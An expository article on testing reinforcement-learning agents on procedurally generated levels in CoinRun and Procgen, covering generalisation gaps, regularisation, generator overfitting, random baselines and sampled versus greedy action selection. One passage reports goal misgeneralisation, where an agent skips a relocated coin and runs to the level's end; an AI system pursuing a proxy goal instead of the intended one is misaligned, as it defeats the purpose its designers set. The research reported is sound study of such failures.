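# Testing game-playing agents on procedurally generated levels, and what the share of levels solved says about reliability

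## How the tests work and what "reliable" can mean

In procedurally generated video games, a program called the level generator builds each level. Reinforcement learning researchers use these games to test game-playing agents because the generator can supply an almost endless number of new levels, so an agent can practise on some and be tested on others it has never seen. The usual score is the share of test levels that the agent solves. Whether a high share is good evidence that the agent will also cope with a change to the game depends on the change.

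### Agents, rewards and memorisation

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation from its environment (here an image of the screen), picks an action such as jumping or moving right, and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. An episode is one attempt at a level, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode. Training adjusts the network to raise the average return.

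The usual training algorithm for these games is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It lets the current policy play for a while, makes the actions that turned out well more probable and the others less so, and then repeats this with the new policy. PPO keeps the ratio between an action's new and old probability close to 1, because large jumps in the policy make training unstable (Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues, 2020, *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*). Implementations often add a small bonus for spreading probability over several actions, which encourages exploration.

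Researchers long scored game-playing agents on the same environments they had trained in. A good score could then mean that the agent had learned to time its jumps and dodge enemies, or that it had memorised which action to take at each point of each level. An agent that plays two million episodes on 100 levels plays each level about 20,000 times, which gives it ample opportunity to memorise. In many games, the same actions from the same starting point always lead to the same outcome, so a memorised sequence works as well as skill. In *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the blog post that announced the game CoinRun, OpenAI compared this practice to testing an image classifier on its training images. Distinguishing skill from memorisation requires testing the agent on levels it has never played.

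### CoinRun, Procgen and the seed

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun for this purpose, a simple platform game seen from the side. The character starts at the far left of the level and must get past stationary obstacles, moving enemies and chasms to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character immediately. The only reward is a fixed positive one for collecting the coin. The episode ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. An optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps, depending on the level.

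The agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on the character. A single image does not show velocity, which the agent needs to know to act optimally, so the original version of CoinRun painted two small squares in the upper left corner to encode horizontal and vertical velocity. A later version dropped the squares, which made the game significantly harder, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

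The generator builds each level from one number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same layout, obstacles and textures. It first draws a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The difficulty influences the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. There are 2<sup>32</sup> seeds, about 4.3 billion. A researcher can fix a training set by picking a list of seeds and use any of the others for testing.

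CoinRun became the first game of Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020). The suite also includes mazes, shooters and other platform games, all with the same image size and 15 actions. Each game has an easy and a hard setting, but these names describe the levels as a whole, and individual levels vary a great deal in difficulty within both. For tests of generalisation, the recommended training set is 500 levels in the hard setting and 200 in the easy one, and the test draws on the full range of levels. That range includes the training levels, but 200 seeds are only about one in 21 million of the 2<sup>32</sup> available.

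This protocol is still in use. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), agents train on seeds 0 to 199 and are tested on levels from seed 200 onwards, with no upper limit. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, also trains on 200 levels but tests on a fixed set of 100, starting at level 1,000.

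### The scores

The solved-level rate is the share of test episodes in which the agent completes the level. In CoinRun, an episode earns either the full reward or nothing, so the rate can be calculated from the average return. If the coin is worth 10 points, an average return of 7.5 means the agent collected it in 75% of episodes.

Other Procgen games need more care. In Miner, for example, the player earns a small reward for each diamond and a larger one for leaving through the exit, so an average return mixes partial progress with completed levels. To combine the games into one score, Procgen's designers rescale each average return *R*:

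*R*<sub>norm</sub> = (*R* − *R*<sub>min</sub>) / (*R*<sub>max</sub> − *R*<sub>min</sub>)

Here *R*<sub>min</sub> is a score that an agent can reach without seeing the screen, and *R*<sub>max</sub> is roughly the best achievable score. For CoinRun, *R*<sub>min</sub> is 5 and *R*<sub>max</sub> is 10, so an agent that solves 75% of levels has a normalised score of 0.5, which a reader could easily mistake for solving half the levels.

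The generalisation gap is the score on the training levels minus the score on held-out levels, which are not used in training. An agent that solves 98% of its training levels and 80% of new ones has a gap of 18 percentage points. Keshari calls this difference the field's headline transfer metric. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes its known weaknesses. If the training and test levels are identical, the gap is zero whatever the agent has learned. An agent that acts at random is also likely to have a gap of about zero, because it plays equally badly on both sets of levels. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend using the gap only to supplement the test score. They consider it useful where assurance matters more than the best expected score, since someone may prefer an agent with a somewhat lower test score if its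 performance in use is less likely to differ from its performance in training.

Both scores normally come from zero-shot tests, in which the agent gets no further training on the test levels. This was a deliberate departure from an earlier benchmark based on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, which allowed agents a million time steps of practice at test time. In a zero-shot test, an agent with memory can still use what it has seen earlier in the same episode, but nothing carries over to the next.

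### Training and test distributions

Kirk and colleagues offer a framework that covers CoinRun and most similar benchmarks. They treat a game as a collection of levels and call whatever specifies one level its context. The context is the seed in CoinRun, while in a simulated robot task it might be a list of settings, such as floor friction and object colour. The context can change only between episodes. It can affect the starting position, the physics, the image and the reward, but not the set of available actions.

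The formal name for such a collection is a contextual Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning environment, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. The contextual version adds a probability distribution *p*(*c*) over contexts *c*. The expected score of a policy π is then an average over levels:

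*R*(π) = E<sub>*c*∼*p*(*c*)</sub>[return of π on level *c*]

A test uses two sets of contexts, one for training and one for testing, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the agent's average performance on the two sets. Researchers still describe procedurally generated levels this way, for instance in *DiscoGen* (2026), which uses procedural generation to design machine-learning tasks.

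Testing an agent on "unseen" levels can mean two different things. In a same-distribution test, the new levels come from the generator used in training, with the same settings. The test measures how well the agent does on the rest of the population from which the training levels were sampled. In a shifted test, or out-of-distribution test in the strict sense, the levels are of a kind that the training generator would rarely or never produce.

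In CoinRun's standard test, "train and test levels are drawn from the same distribution," according to the published version of the paper. Kirk and colleagues classify the whole Procgen benchmark as same-distribution testing. CoinRun's held-out levels have new layouts, but the coin is still at the far right, the physics are the same, and the textures come from the same set.

Tests of this kind are nevertheless sometimes called "out-of-distribution". Sedlmeier and colleagues trained each of their agents on four CoinRun levels, let it play levels from the unrestricted generator, and labelled everything it met there out-of-distribution. This matched their definition of the term, which covered any state the agent had not encountered in training. Under that definition, every test on held-out levels is out-of-distribution, even when the levels are ordinary. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement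 Learning* (2021) also has "OOD test environments" based on CoinRun, but these place the coin where the training generator never puts it. A reader who sees a CoinRun score labelled out-of-distribution has to check which of the two tests produced it.

It can be unclear whether a test on harder levels counts as a shifted test. The first version of the CoinRun paper reported test scores on high-difficulty levels only, to separate good agents from mediocre ones more clearly. Such levels also occur in training, so this choice changes only their proportion. In *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024), agents train on 500 CoinRun levels and are then tested on harder levels outside that set. If the 500 levels were drawn in CoinRun's usual way, they already include all three difficulties, and the test again only gives hard levels more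 weight. It is a shifted test in the strict sense only if the hardest levels were missing from training.

### What changes, and what "reliable" then means

A perturbation is a specified change that a tester makes to the level, the image, the dynamics or the executed actions to see whether the agent still performs well. An agent is reliable to perturbation to the extent that it keeps succeeding at the intended task under a stated set of these changes. The set matters because "reliable" means something different for each kind of change.

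| Change | What differs from training | What a "reliable" agent does |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Only the random draw of levels | Solves most levels of the kind it practised on |
| Moved goal | The position of the coin | Heads for the coin wherever it lies |
| Altered images | Backgrounds, textures or colours | Acts correctly when a familiar situation looks different |
| Altered dynamics or actions | The physics, or the action that is carried out | Recovers when a movement does not have its usual effect |
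| Levels chosen to make the agent fail | The way of selecting levels | Succeeds even on the hardest levels in the stated set |

The standard test makes only the first of these changes. Kirk and colleagues classify the levels of a Procgen game as differing in their states (which objects are where) and images, but sharing the same dynamics and reward function. The share of levels an agent solves on new seeds is therefore not direct evidence of how it would handle altered physics.

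*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that CoinRun always places the coin at the rightmost end of the level by default, and that the experimenters had to modify the game to put it elsewhere. In the default game, collecting the coin and running to the right-hand end earn the same reward on every level, so testing on more held-out levels from the default generator cannot show which of the two the agent has learned to do. With the coin elsewhere, an agent can fail in two ways that the solved-level rate does not distinguish. It may die or get stuck, which is a failure of skill. Or it may clear every obstacle, pass the coin and reach the end of the level safely, which is goal misgeneralisation, where the agent keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal.

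New seeds are again not enough to test an agent on altered images, because ordinary CoinRun levels already vary in appearance. The tester has to hold back some of the visual themes from training. CoinRun has 34 themes for backgrounds, 6 for the ground, 5 for the character and 9 for obstacles. In *Network Randomization* (2019), agents train on 500 levels that use half of the themes, then are tested on 1,000 different levels that use the other half. The task and the rules stay the same. If the score drops by more than new layouts alone would cause, this suggests that the policy relies on details of appearance.

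Changes to the dynamics vary in size, so a claim of reliability needs to state the range it covers. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines two values that the agent has seen separately but never together. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 goes beyond anything in training and is considerably harder. Instead of changing the physics, a tester can replace the agent's action with a random one, with a fixed probability at each step. Cobbe and colleagues did this in CoinRun to improve training, but it can also serve as a perturbation at test time. At a probability of 10%, an episode of 100 steps would include about ten replacements, any of which could happen at the edge of a chasm.

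Unlike the other tests in the table, the search for failures in the last row doesn't need unusual levels. It can use the training generator and look for the seeds on which the agent does worst. It therefore measures the lowest score over a set of levels, whereas the solved-level rate is an average. Robust reinforcement learning, a neighbouring field, trains agents with this worst case as the objective. An agent that fails on one level in a thousand has an excellent average, but a thorough search will find the levels on which it fails. The search must first exclude levels that nobody could complete, because it would otherwise stop at an impossible level, which reveals nothing about the agent. Procgen's designers believe that more than 99% of levels in each game are solvable, but they do not guarantee it for every level.

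## Experiments on levels the agent has not seen

Same-distribution tests show how many levels an agent has to practise on before it plays new levels as well as the practised ones. In CoinRun, agents needed several thousand, far more than earlier studies had used for training.

### Training sets of different sizes in CoinRun

In 2018, Cobbe and colleagues trained nine CoinRun agents, each on a different number of levels. Eight had fixed training sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels. The ninth played a newly generated level in every episode, about 2 million different levels in total. All nine trained with PPO for 256 million time steps. The researchers then measured the share of levels each agent solved, both on its training levels and on new ones, using 10,000 episodes for each measurement. They repeated the experiment five times, with new training sets each time.

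The experiments used two convolutional neural networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. Nature-CNN has three convolutional layers and comes from well-known work on Atari games. IMPALA-CNN is deeper and has residual blocks, which add their input to their output through a shortcut. This makes a deep network easier to train.

| Training levels | IMPALA-CNN, training levels (%) | IMPALA-CNN, new levels (%) | Nature-CNN, training levels (%) | Nature-CNN, new levels (%) |
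|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 99.45 | 66.79 |
| 500 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 97.85 | 70.54 |
| 1,000 | 97.71 | 84.84 | 95.70 | 72.51 |
| 4,000 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 90.18 | 78.35 |
| 16,000 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 89.24 | 87.58 |
| Unlimited | 98.11 | 98.29 | 90.87 | 90.04 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. Two thirds is a modest result, since in the later Procgen version of CoinRun a policy that receives no image of the screen gets the coin about half the time.

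As the training set grew, IMPALA-CNN consistently solved between 97.7% and 99.4% of its training levels, while the share of new levels it solved rose from 67% to 98%. A researcher who looked only at the training levels would have seen almost no difference between an agent that fails on a third of new levels and one that fails on about 2% of them.

The smaller network improved more slowly. With 4,000 training levels, its generalisation gap was still 12 percentage points, compared with 2 for IMPALA-CNN. With unlimited levels, the gap fell below one point, but the agent still failed on 10% of new levels.

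These rates are fairly precise. If the true rate is 80%, an estimate from 10,000 independent episodes has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The standard deviation across the five repeats, which also reflects the choice of training levels, never exceeded 2.3 points in the experiment.

Cobbe and colleagues prefer to train agents on a fixed set of levels and test them on others, because only training on a fixed set directly measures how well an agent applies what it learned from a limited number of levels to new ones. With an unlimited supply of levels, researchers could skip the separate test. Every training level would be new, so the training score would already measure performance on unseen levels, and they could compare agents by how fast they improve. But well-chosen training settings, such as the learning rate, can make an agent learn faster without making it better at generalizing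 from a limited set.

### Getting more out of 500 levels

Overfitting is an old problem in image classification, where researchers use various regularisation techniques to reduce it. Cobbe and colleagues tried four of these techniques on IMPALA-CNN agents trained on 500 levels.

L2 regularisation adds a penalty for large network weights to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = loss<sub>PPO</sub> + *w* · Σ θ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>2</sup>

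Here the θ<sub>*i*</sub> are the weights and *w* sets the strength of the penalty. Memorising many separate cases tends to require large weights, so the penalty pushes training towards smoother rules. The researchers tried values of *w* up to 2.5 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, and 10<sup>−4</sup> worked best.

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training, so that the policy cannot depend on any one of them. A dropout probability of 0.1 worked best. Agents with dropout learned more slowly, and the researchers trained them for 512 million steps instead of 256 million. Dropout narrowed the generalisation gap, but by less than L2 regularisation did.

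The researchers augmented the data by covering several random rectangles of each image with random colours, which makes it harder for the agent to recognise a level by a particular patch of background. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network using their average and spread in the current batch of training data. At test time it uses a running average of those statistics. Both techniques raised the score on new levels.

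Combining L2 regularisation, data augmentation and batch normalisation worked only slightly better than the best of the three alone. Cobbe and colleagues take this as a sign that the techniques address similar causes of overfitting. Taking random actions during training helped more than any of these techniques. A larger network also did better than the standard IMPALA-CNN. It had five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels in each layer. Networks larger than this brought diminishing gains and took much longer to train.

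These techniques change which policy the agent learns, out of the many that fit the 500 training levels. They add no information about what other levels look like, so how well they work on new levels depends on whether the learned policy suits the rest of the generator's output.

### Why some games need more levels

The same researchers ran the experiment on two more games. In RandomMazes, the agent has 500 steps to find the goal in a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide, and it sees only the 9 by 9 patch of cells around it. The researchers added a memory component, an LSTM, to IMPALA-CNN because an agent with such a limited view needs to remember where it has been.

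Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92.09% of those mazes but only 68.13% of new ones, while CoinRun agents trained on 1,000 levels solved 84.84% of new levels. The maze agents needed 64,000 training mazes to solve 97.71% of new ones, a rate that CoinRun agents reached with 16,000 levels. With 128,000 training mazes, the agents solved new mazes about as often as training mazes (99.1% and 99.06%).

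A training set that is ample for one game can be far too small for another, even if both look simple to a person. The need for memory may be part of the reason. Cobbe and colleagues question whether LSTMs are well suited to generalising in games that require memory, although the agents did approach optimal play with enough levels and training time.

The other game, CoinRun-Platforms, scatters several coins over a larger level. Each coin is worth one point, and collecting them all earns nine more. After 2 billion training steps, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. Agents trained on 1,600 levels averaged 10.4 and 8.9. With unlimited training levels, both averages were about 16.

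The training score drops at first because an agent can memorise 100 levels, but 1,600 are harder to memorise. The later rise from 10.4 to 16 is more surprising, because image classifiers generally do worse on their training data as the training set grows.

Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in training score with more levels to what they call an implicit curriculum. Levels vary in difficulty, and the easier ones let the agent earn some reward early in training. With many levels, the agent is more likely to learn skills that work on all of them, such as jumping onto a platform or avoiding a monster. It can then generalise within the training set, using these skills on harder levels that it would not have solved by trial and error.

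Evidence from Procgen fits this explanation. For each of eight Procgen games, including CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues trained a PPO agent on a single hard level. An agent that starts with random actions is extremely unlikely to reach any reward on such a level, and after 200 million steps the average return was zero in all eight games. The result shows that training on one level can be harder than training on thousands. It does not show that training on a single level always fails, because these levels were chosen for their difficulty.

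The rise in CoinRun-Platforms may partly reflect learning speed. Agents trained on unlimited levels needed about 6 billion steps to reach their final average of roughly 20 points, so they were still improving when they were scored after 2 billion steps.

### The same experiment in 16 games

Procgen's designers repeated the CoinRun experiment in all 16 of the benchmark's games, with training sets from 100 to 100,000 levels. They trained the agents for 200 million steps, with four runs per setting. In almost every game the agents strongly overfitted small training sets, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and unseen levels. In many games, as in the earlier CoinRun experiment, training scores rose with the number of levels once the training set had passed a certain size.

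These curves take a lot of computing time to produce. A single run of 200 million steps takes about 24 hours on one graphics processor, and each game needs several runs for every size of training set. For routine comparisons the designers therefore used a training set of 500 hard levels, about the size at which agents begin to generalise. The easy protocol needs 25 million steps and about 3 hours per run.

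The standard Procgen score therefore measures how well a method performs after training on few levels. A method with a low score might still do well if trained on 10,000 levels. In some games, agents trained on 500 levels score about the same on training levels and unseen levels only because they play badly on both.

Network size mattered here too. The designers multiplied the number of channels in IMPALA-CNN by two and by four, which multiplies the number of weights by about 4 and 16. The larger networks needed fewer steps to learn and scored better on new levels, though the gains varied by game. Nature-CNN, which had solved 90% of CoinRun levels in the earlier study, learned almost nothing on Procgen as a whole.

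Another experiment tested the older practice of training on a fixed series of levels, as in most Atari research. Each episode started on the same first level and continued until the agent failed a level. Agents could in principle reach any number of levels, but they rarely got past the twentieth. In most games they became competent on the first several levels, and their rising scores looked like steady progress.

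The designers then tested the trained agents on levels in random order. Scores collapsed, and the designers concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the wider population of levels. The agents had trained mostly on a very small set of levels, because an agent that seldom passes level 20 spends most of its time on the levels before it. The order of levels also never changed during training, which favoured memorisation. The experiment used the easy setting, so difficult levels cannot account for the result.

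### Agents that overfit the level generator

Training on an unlimited supply of levels prevents an agent from memorising individual ones, but the agent can still specialise in the kind of level its generator produces. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, tested this with four simple games that already had human-designed levels: Zelda, Solarfox, Frogs and Boulderdash. For each game they wrote a generator with a difficulty setting between 0 and 1. Raising the setting adds enemies or objects and makes the layout more complex. In Frogs and Boulderdash it also makes the level larger.

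The researchers compared two ways of training agents on generated levels. Some agents always trained at the highest difficulty. For others, the difficulty started at zero, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. They then tested the agents on 30 generated levels at difficulty 0.5, 30 at difficulty 1, and five human-designed levels. The human-designed levels didn't come from the generator, so their distribution differed from that of the training levels.

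The table gives the average score as a percentage of the maximum possible score, calculated from the published results. For each game, it shows the training method that did better on generated levels of difficulty 1.

| Game | Training method | Generated levels, difficulty 1 | Five human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | Highest difficulty throughout | 63% | 62% |
| Zelda | Adaptive difficulty | 66% | 29% |
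| Boulderdash | Highest difficulty throughout | 28% | 14% |
| Frogs | Adaptive difficulty | 57% | 0% |

The Frogs result is the clearest, because the score in that game is the share of episodes won. Agents that won 57% of episodes on the hardest generated levels won none on the five human-designed levels, a failure that testing only on levels generated from new seeds would not have revealed.

In Solarfox, by contrast, the agent did about as well on human-designed levels as on generated ones. This result comes from a single training run, whereas most of the others are averages over four.

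Justesen and colleagues examined whether the difference between the generated and human-designed levels could explain these results. They generated 1,000 levels per game and plotted them on a two-dimensional map, with similar levels close together. The maps for Boulderdash and Solarfox were consistent with the scores. In Boulderdash, all five human-designed levels lay far from the generated ones, because the human-designed levels have a fixed amount of open space while the generated levels look like caves. In Solarfox, the human-designed levels fell inside clusters of generated ones.

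The other two games fit this pattern less well. One human-designed Frogs level has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four lie near a cluster of generated levels, and the researchers could not explain why the agents failed on those as well. In Zelda, the human-designed levels did not stand out from the generated ones on the map, yet the agents' scores fell by more than half. Levels can evidently be similar by a general measure of layout and still differ in ways that affect the policy's performance.

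In Boulderdash, the advantage of agents trained with the adaptive method over random play shrank as the levels became less like those they had practised on, even on levels from the same generator. Training never got past a difficulty of 0.2, because the agents kept dying. At difficulty 0.5 they averaged 11.8 points, against 6.3 for random play, and at difficulty 1 they averaged 4.9 against 3.7. On the human-designed levels they did slightly worse than random play.

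Adaptive difficulty also makes the implicit curriculum deliberate. In Frogs, agents that trained only on the hardest levels won none of them after 40 million steps, while agents that began with easy levels reached the 57% win rate. In Boulderdash, adaptive difficulty held agents back by keeping them on easy levels throughout training.

### Procgen results in 2025 and 2026

Procgen's standard protocols remain difficult for current methods. One recent attempt to improve on PPO uses Q-learning, a family of methods that estimate the future return of each available action and choose the action with the highest estimate. In the original Procgen study, a Q-learning method called Rainbow beat PPO in several games but was much less consistent across the suite.

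*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* presents a version of deep Q-learning that averages the estimates of several networks and limits how much overestimates reinforce themselves. After 25 million steps on 200 easy levels, its average normalised score on new levels was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for PPO. Both scores are well below the best achievable score, which is roughly 1.

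The median across games rose only from 0.38 to 0.40, while the average of the middle half of the scores rose from 0.27 to 0.39. The PPO figures come from the original Procgen study, so differences in the test procedure may account for some of the improvement. The largest gains were in games with frequent rewards, such as BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot. Chaser, Heist and Maze remained hard, which the researchers attribute to rare rewards and the need to plan far ahead.

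Regularisation is also still an active line of work. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, penalise the policy network directly for behaving in a complicated way. They take two inputs, blend them in varying proportions and record how the network's output changes along the way from one to the other. They then fit a polynomial to this curve and calculate its "effective degree":

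ED = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *k* · |*c*<sub>*k*</sub>|

The number *c*<sub>*k*</sub> is the weight of the polynomial's component of degree *k*. An output has a low effective degree if it changes along a nearly straight line and a high one if it swings up and down. Training minimises the usual PPO loss plus a multiple of the effective degree. L2 regularisation also favours simpler policies, but it shrinks the network's weights, whereas this penalty applies to what the network computes.

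Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 500 hard levels of four Procgen games and tested them on new levels. Agents trained with the penalty reached higher final scores than plain PPO agents in Dodgeball, FruitBot and StarPilot, and learned faster in Jumper. The experiment had three training runs per game and did not include Maze or Heist.

### Maze and Heist

In Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. In Heist, the player must collect coloured keys and open the matching locks to reach a gem. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) say in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* that these are the hardest Procgen games to generalise in, and that for years new methods did only slightly better than a random walk. They credit the first substantial improvement to a 2023 paper from their group, which found that exploratory behaviour can carry over to new levels better than behaviour aimed only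 at maximising reward.

Trying a corridor, noticing a dead end and turning back works in any maze, whereas a shortest path to the cheese is specific to one. The researchers therefore changed how people demonstrated the game so that the agent would learn the habit of searching.

Two networks learned by behavioural cloning, in which a network is trained to predict a human player's next action. One network copied players who saw the whole maze, and the other copied "blindfolded" experts, who saw only the area right around the character and had to explore. The recordings of both groups contained the full image, so the networks had the same view of the game and differed only in whose behaviour they copied. Both networks also had a memory, since a player's decision to turn back depends on where the player has already been.

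In the main experiment, players supplied 20 successful attempts on each of 200 easy levels, and the researchers trained each network ten times. In both games, the two networks came close to the maximum score on the training levels. On new levels, the network that copied blindfolded players kept improving during training, while the other network's score fell slightly.

Blindfolded players took longer routes (an average of 51.6 steps in Maze, against 28.6 without the blindfold), so their recordings also contained more data. To check whether this explained the advantage, Zisselman and colleagues ran a second Maze experiment, giving one network more than twice as many ordinary demonstrations. They also compared the results with an earlier study that cloned a trained PPO agent.

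| Who gave the demonstrations | Training levels | Attempts | Total steps | Score on new mazes (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players who saw the whole maze | 100 | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| The same, with more attempts | 100 | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Blindfolded players | 100 | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |
| PPO agent, earlier study | 200 | 15,385 | 1,000,000 | 4.46 |

The cheese is worth 10 points and is the only reward, so a score of 6.37 means the network solved about 64% of new mazes. Doubling the ordinary data added only 3 percentage points, so the extra steps are an unlikely explanation. The other scores are low even by Procgen's own standard, which assigns 5 points on easy mazes to a policy that cannot see the screen.

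The researchers support their explanation with a mathematical bound. It limits how far, on average, the copied policy can fall short of the best policy on levels from the same generator. Leaving out constants, the shortfall is at most

*R* · *H* · ( ε<sub>expert</sub> + ε<sub>fit</sub> + √( *I* · |*A*| · log(|*A*|/δ) / *m* ) + log(|Π| · *m*/δ) / *n* )

*R* is the highest possible return and *H* the maximum number of steps. The two ε terms measure how often the demonstrator departs from the best policy and how often the network fails to match the demonstrations. |*A*| is the number of actions, |Π| the number of policies the network could represent, *m* the number of training levels and *n* the number of attempts on each. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

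The important quantity is *I*, the amount of information about the particular level that goes into the demonstrator's decisions. It appears in the same term as *m*, so halving *I* reduces that term as much as doubling the number of training levels. Blindfolding the demonstrator lowers *I*, and it does not increase ε<sub>expert</sub> if the slower route still counts as an optimal policy, as it can in a game that rewards only reaching the goal.

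The bound supports the direction of the effect but is too loose to predict its size. A Maze episode can last 500 steps, so even ignoring the omitted constants, the bound rules nothing out unless the expression in brackets is below 1/500. The derivation also assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way after the same history, which is only approximately true of human players.

The 64% is not directly comparable with the score of an agent that learns from reward. Human demonstrations show a network how to search a maze, while a PPO agent has to learn this from a reward it receives only when it finds the cheese.

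## Audits of how the scores are computed

A score on new levels means little unless we know how an agent with no skill would score on the same levels. The score also depends on how the test program turns the network's output into actions. In one Procgen game, Keshari found that the same trained networks scored five times as much as random play under one common method and half as much as random play under another.

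### The random floor

Keshari trained PPO agents for 8 million steps on 200 easy levels of each of eight Procgen games. Each game had six agents, three using the IMPALA-CNN network and three using a variant that also combines image features at several scales. Keshari tested each agent on its training levels and on 100 held-out levels. Each test used three random draws of levels with 128 episodes per draw, so each score is an average over 384 episodes.

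The random floor is the score of a policy that picks each of the 15 actions with equal probability. Keshari measured it using the same test program and the same samples of levels used for the trained agents.

In some games, random play solves a surprisingly large share of levels. It averaged 3.28 points on CoinRun's held-out levels, where each solved level earns 10 points, so it solved about 33% of them. In Heist, which is scored the same way, it solved about 32%. An agent that solves 30% of new levels in either game may therefore have learned nothing that helps on them.

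Scoring random play on both the training and held-out levels gives a reference point for an agent's generalisation gap. In Heist, random play scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out ones, a gap of 0.39 points with no training. Sampling error alone could produce a difference of this size, but a reader who assumed that random play had no gap would attach more importance to an agent's gap of half a point.

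### Sampled and greedy play

A policy gives each action a probability, so the test program needs an action rule to choose the agent's action. It can sample, which means drawing an action at random according to the probabilities, or play greedily, which means always taking the most probable action.

Suppose a network in some situation assigns a 30% probability to moving right, 28% to jumping, and spreads the remaining 42% over the other actions. A sampling agent moves right on 30% of its visits to that situation, while a greedy agent moves right every time. If the network had assigned 99% to moving right, the two agents would behave almost identically. The choice between sampling and greedy selection therefore matters most for policies that don't strongly favor one action.

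Keshari tested every agent both ways. The table shows the average points on held-out levels.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

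In Miner, all six agents beat random play when they sampled their actions and did worse than random play when they acted greedily. In CoinRun, the agents solved about 57% of new levels when sampling and 36% when greedy, compared with 33% for random play. In Heist, they solved about 29% of new levels when sampling, which is statistically indistinguishable from random play's 32%, and about 5% when greedy.

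The CoinRun averages combine results from two networks that performed differently. With greedy play, the agents with the IMPALA-CNN network solved about 48% of new levels, and the agents with the other network solved 23%.

Greedy play did better than sampling in all six FruitBot runs and in five of the six BossFight runs, so no fixed adjustment can convert scores from one rule to the other. After a correction for testing eight games at once, the sampled agents were significantly above the floor in StarPilot, FruitBot, CoinRun, Miner and Dodgeball. The results for BigFish and BossFight were inconclusive with six runs.

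Researchers sometimes use the entropy of a policy to judge whether training has settled:

*H* = −Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π(*a*) · ln π(*a*)

Here π(*a*) is the probability of action *a*. The entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and reaches its maximum of ln 15, about 2.71, when all 15 actions are equally likely. In Keshari's study, the entropy ranged from 1.79 in StarPilot, where the two action rules gave similar scores, to 2.57 in Heist, 95% of the maximum.

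High entropy is a reason to check the action rule, but it does not prove the agent plays badly. The Miner policies had an entropy of 2.09, 77% of the maximum, yet scored far above the floor when sampled. Some of the entropy is harmless because many of the 15 actions do the same thing. Keshari counted four distinct effects in FruitBot and eleven in StarPilot. In each game, between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from spreading probability over actions with identical effects.

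### Why greedy play can be worse than chance

Keshari's proposed explanation is that a greedy agent can get trapped in a mistake. Procgen's games are deterministic, so an agent that walks into a wall and sees the same image afterwards will choose the same action again, possibly until time runs out. This can happen even if the agent scores the wrong action only slightly above the others. A random player will eventually do something else and may reach the goal by chance.

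A mathematical argument by Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* makes this explanation plausible. They consider a game in which an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its category until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. For the training pictures, the best policy always gives the known answer. With a new picture the agent can be wrong, and if its policy is deterministic and has no memory, it will repeat the same wrong guess forever.

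Suppose the agent's training leaves a 90% chance that a picture shows a shirt and a 10% chance that it shows a coat. If the agent guesses "shirt" with probability *q*, it needs an average of 1/*q* guesses when the answer is a shirt and 1/(1 − *q*) when it is a coat. The expected number of guesses is therefore

0.9/*q* + 0.1/(1 − *q*)

The average number of guesses is lowest at *q* = 0.75, where it is 1.6. A greedy agent has *q* = 1, which makes the second term infinite. In general, the average is lowest when the agent guesses each category with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. An agent with memory could do even better by guessing "shirt" first and then switching to "coat".

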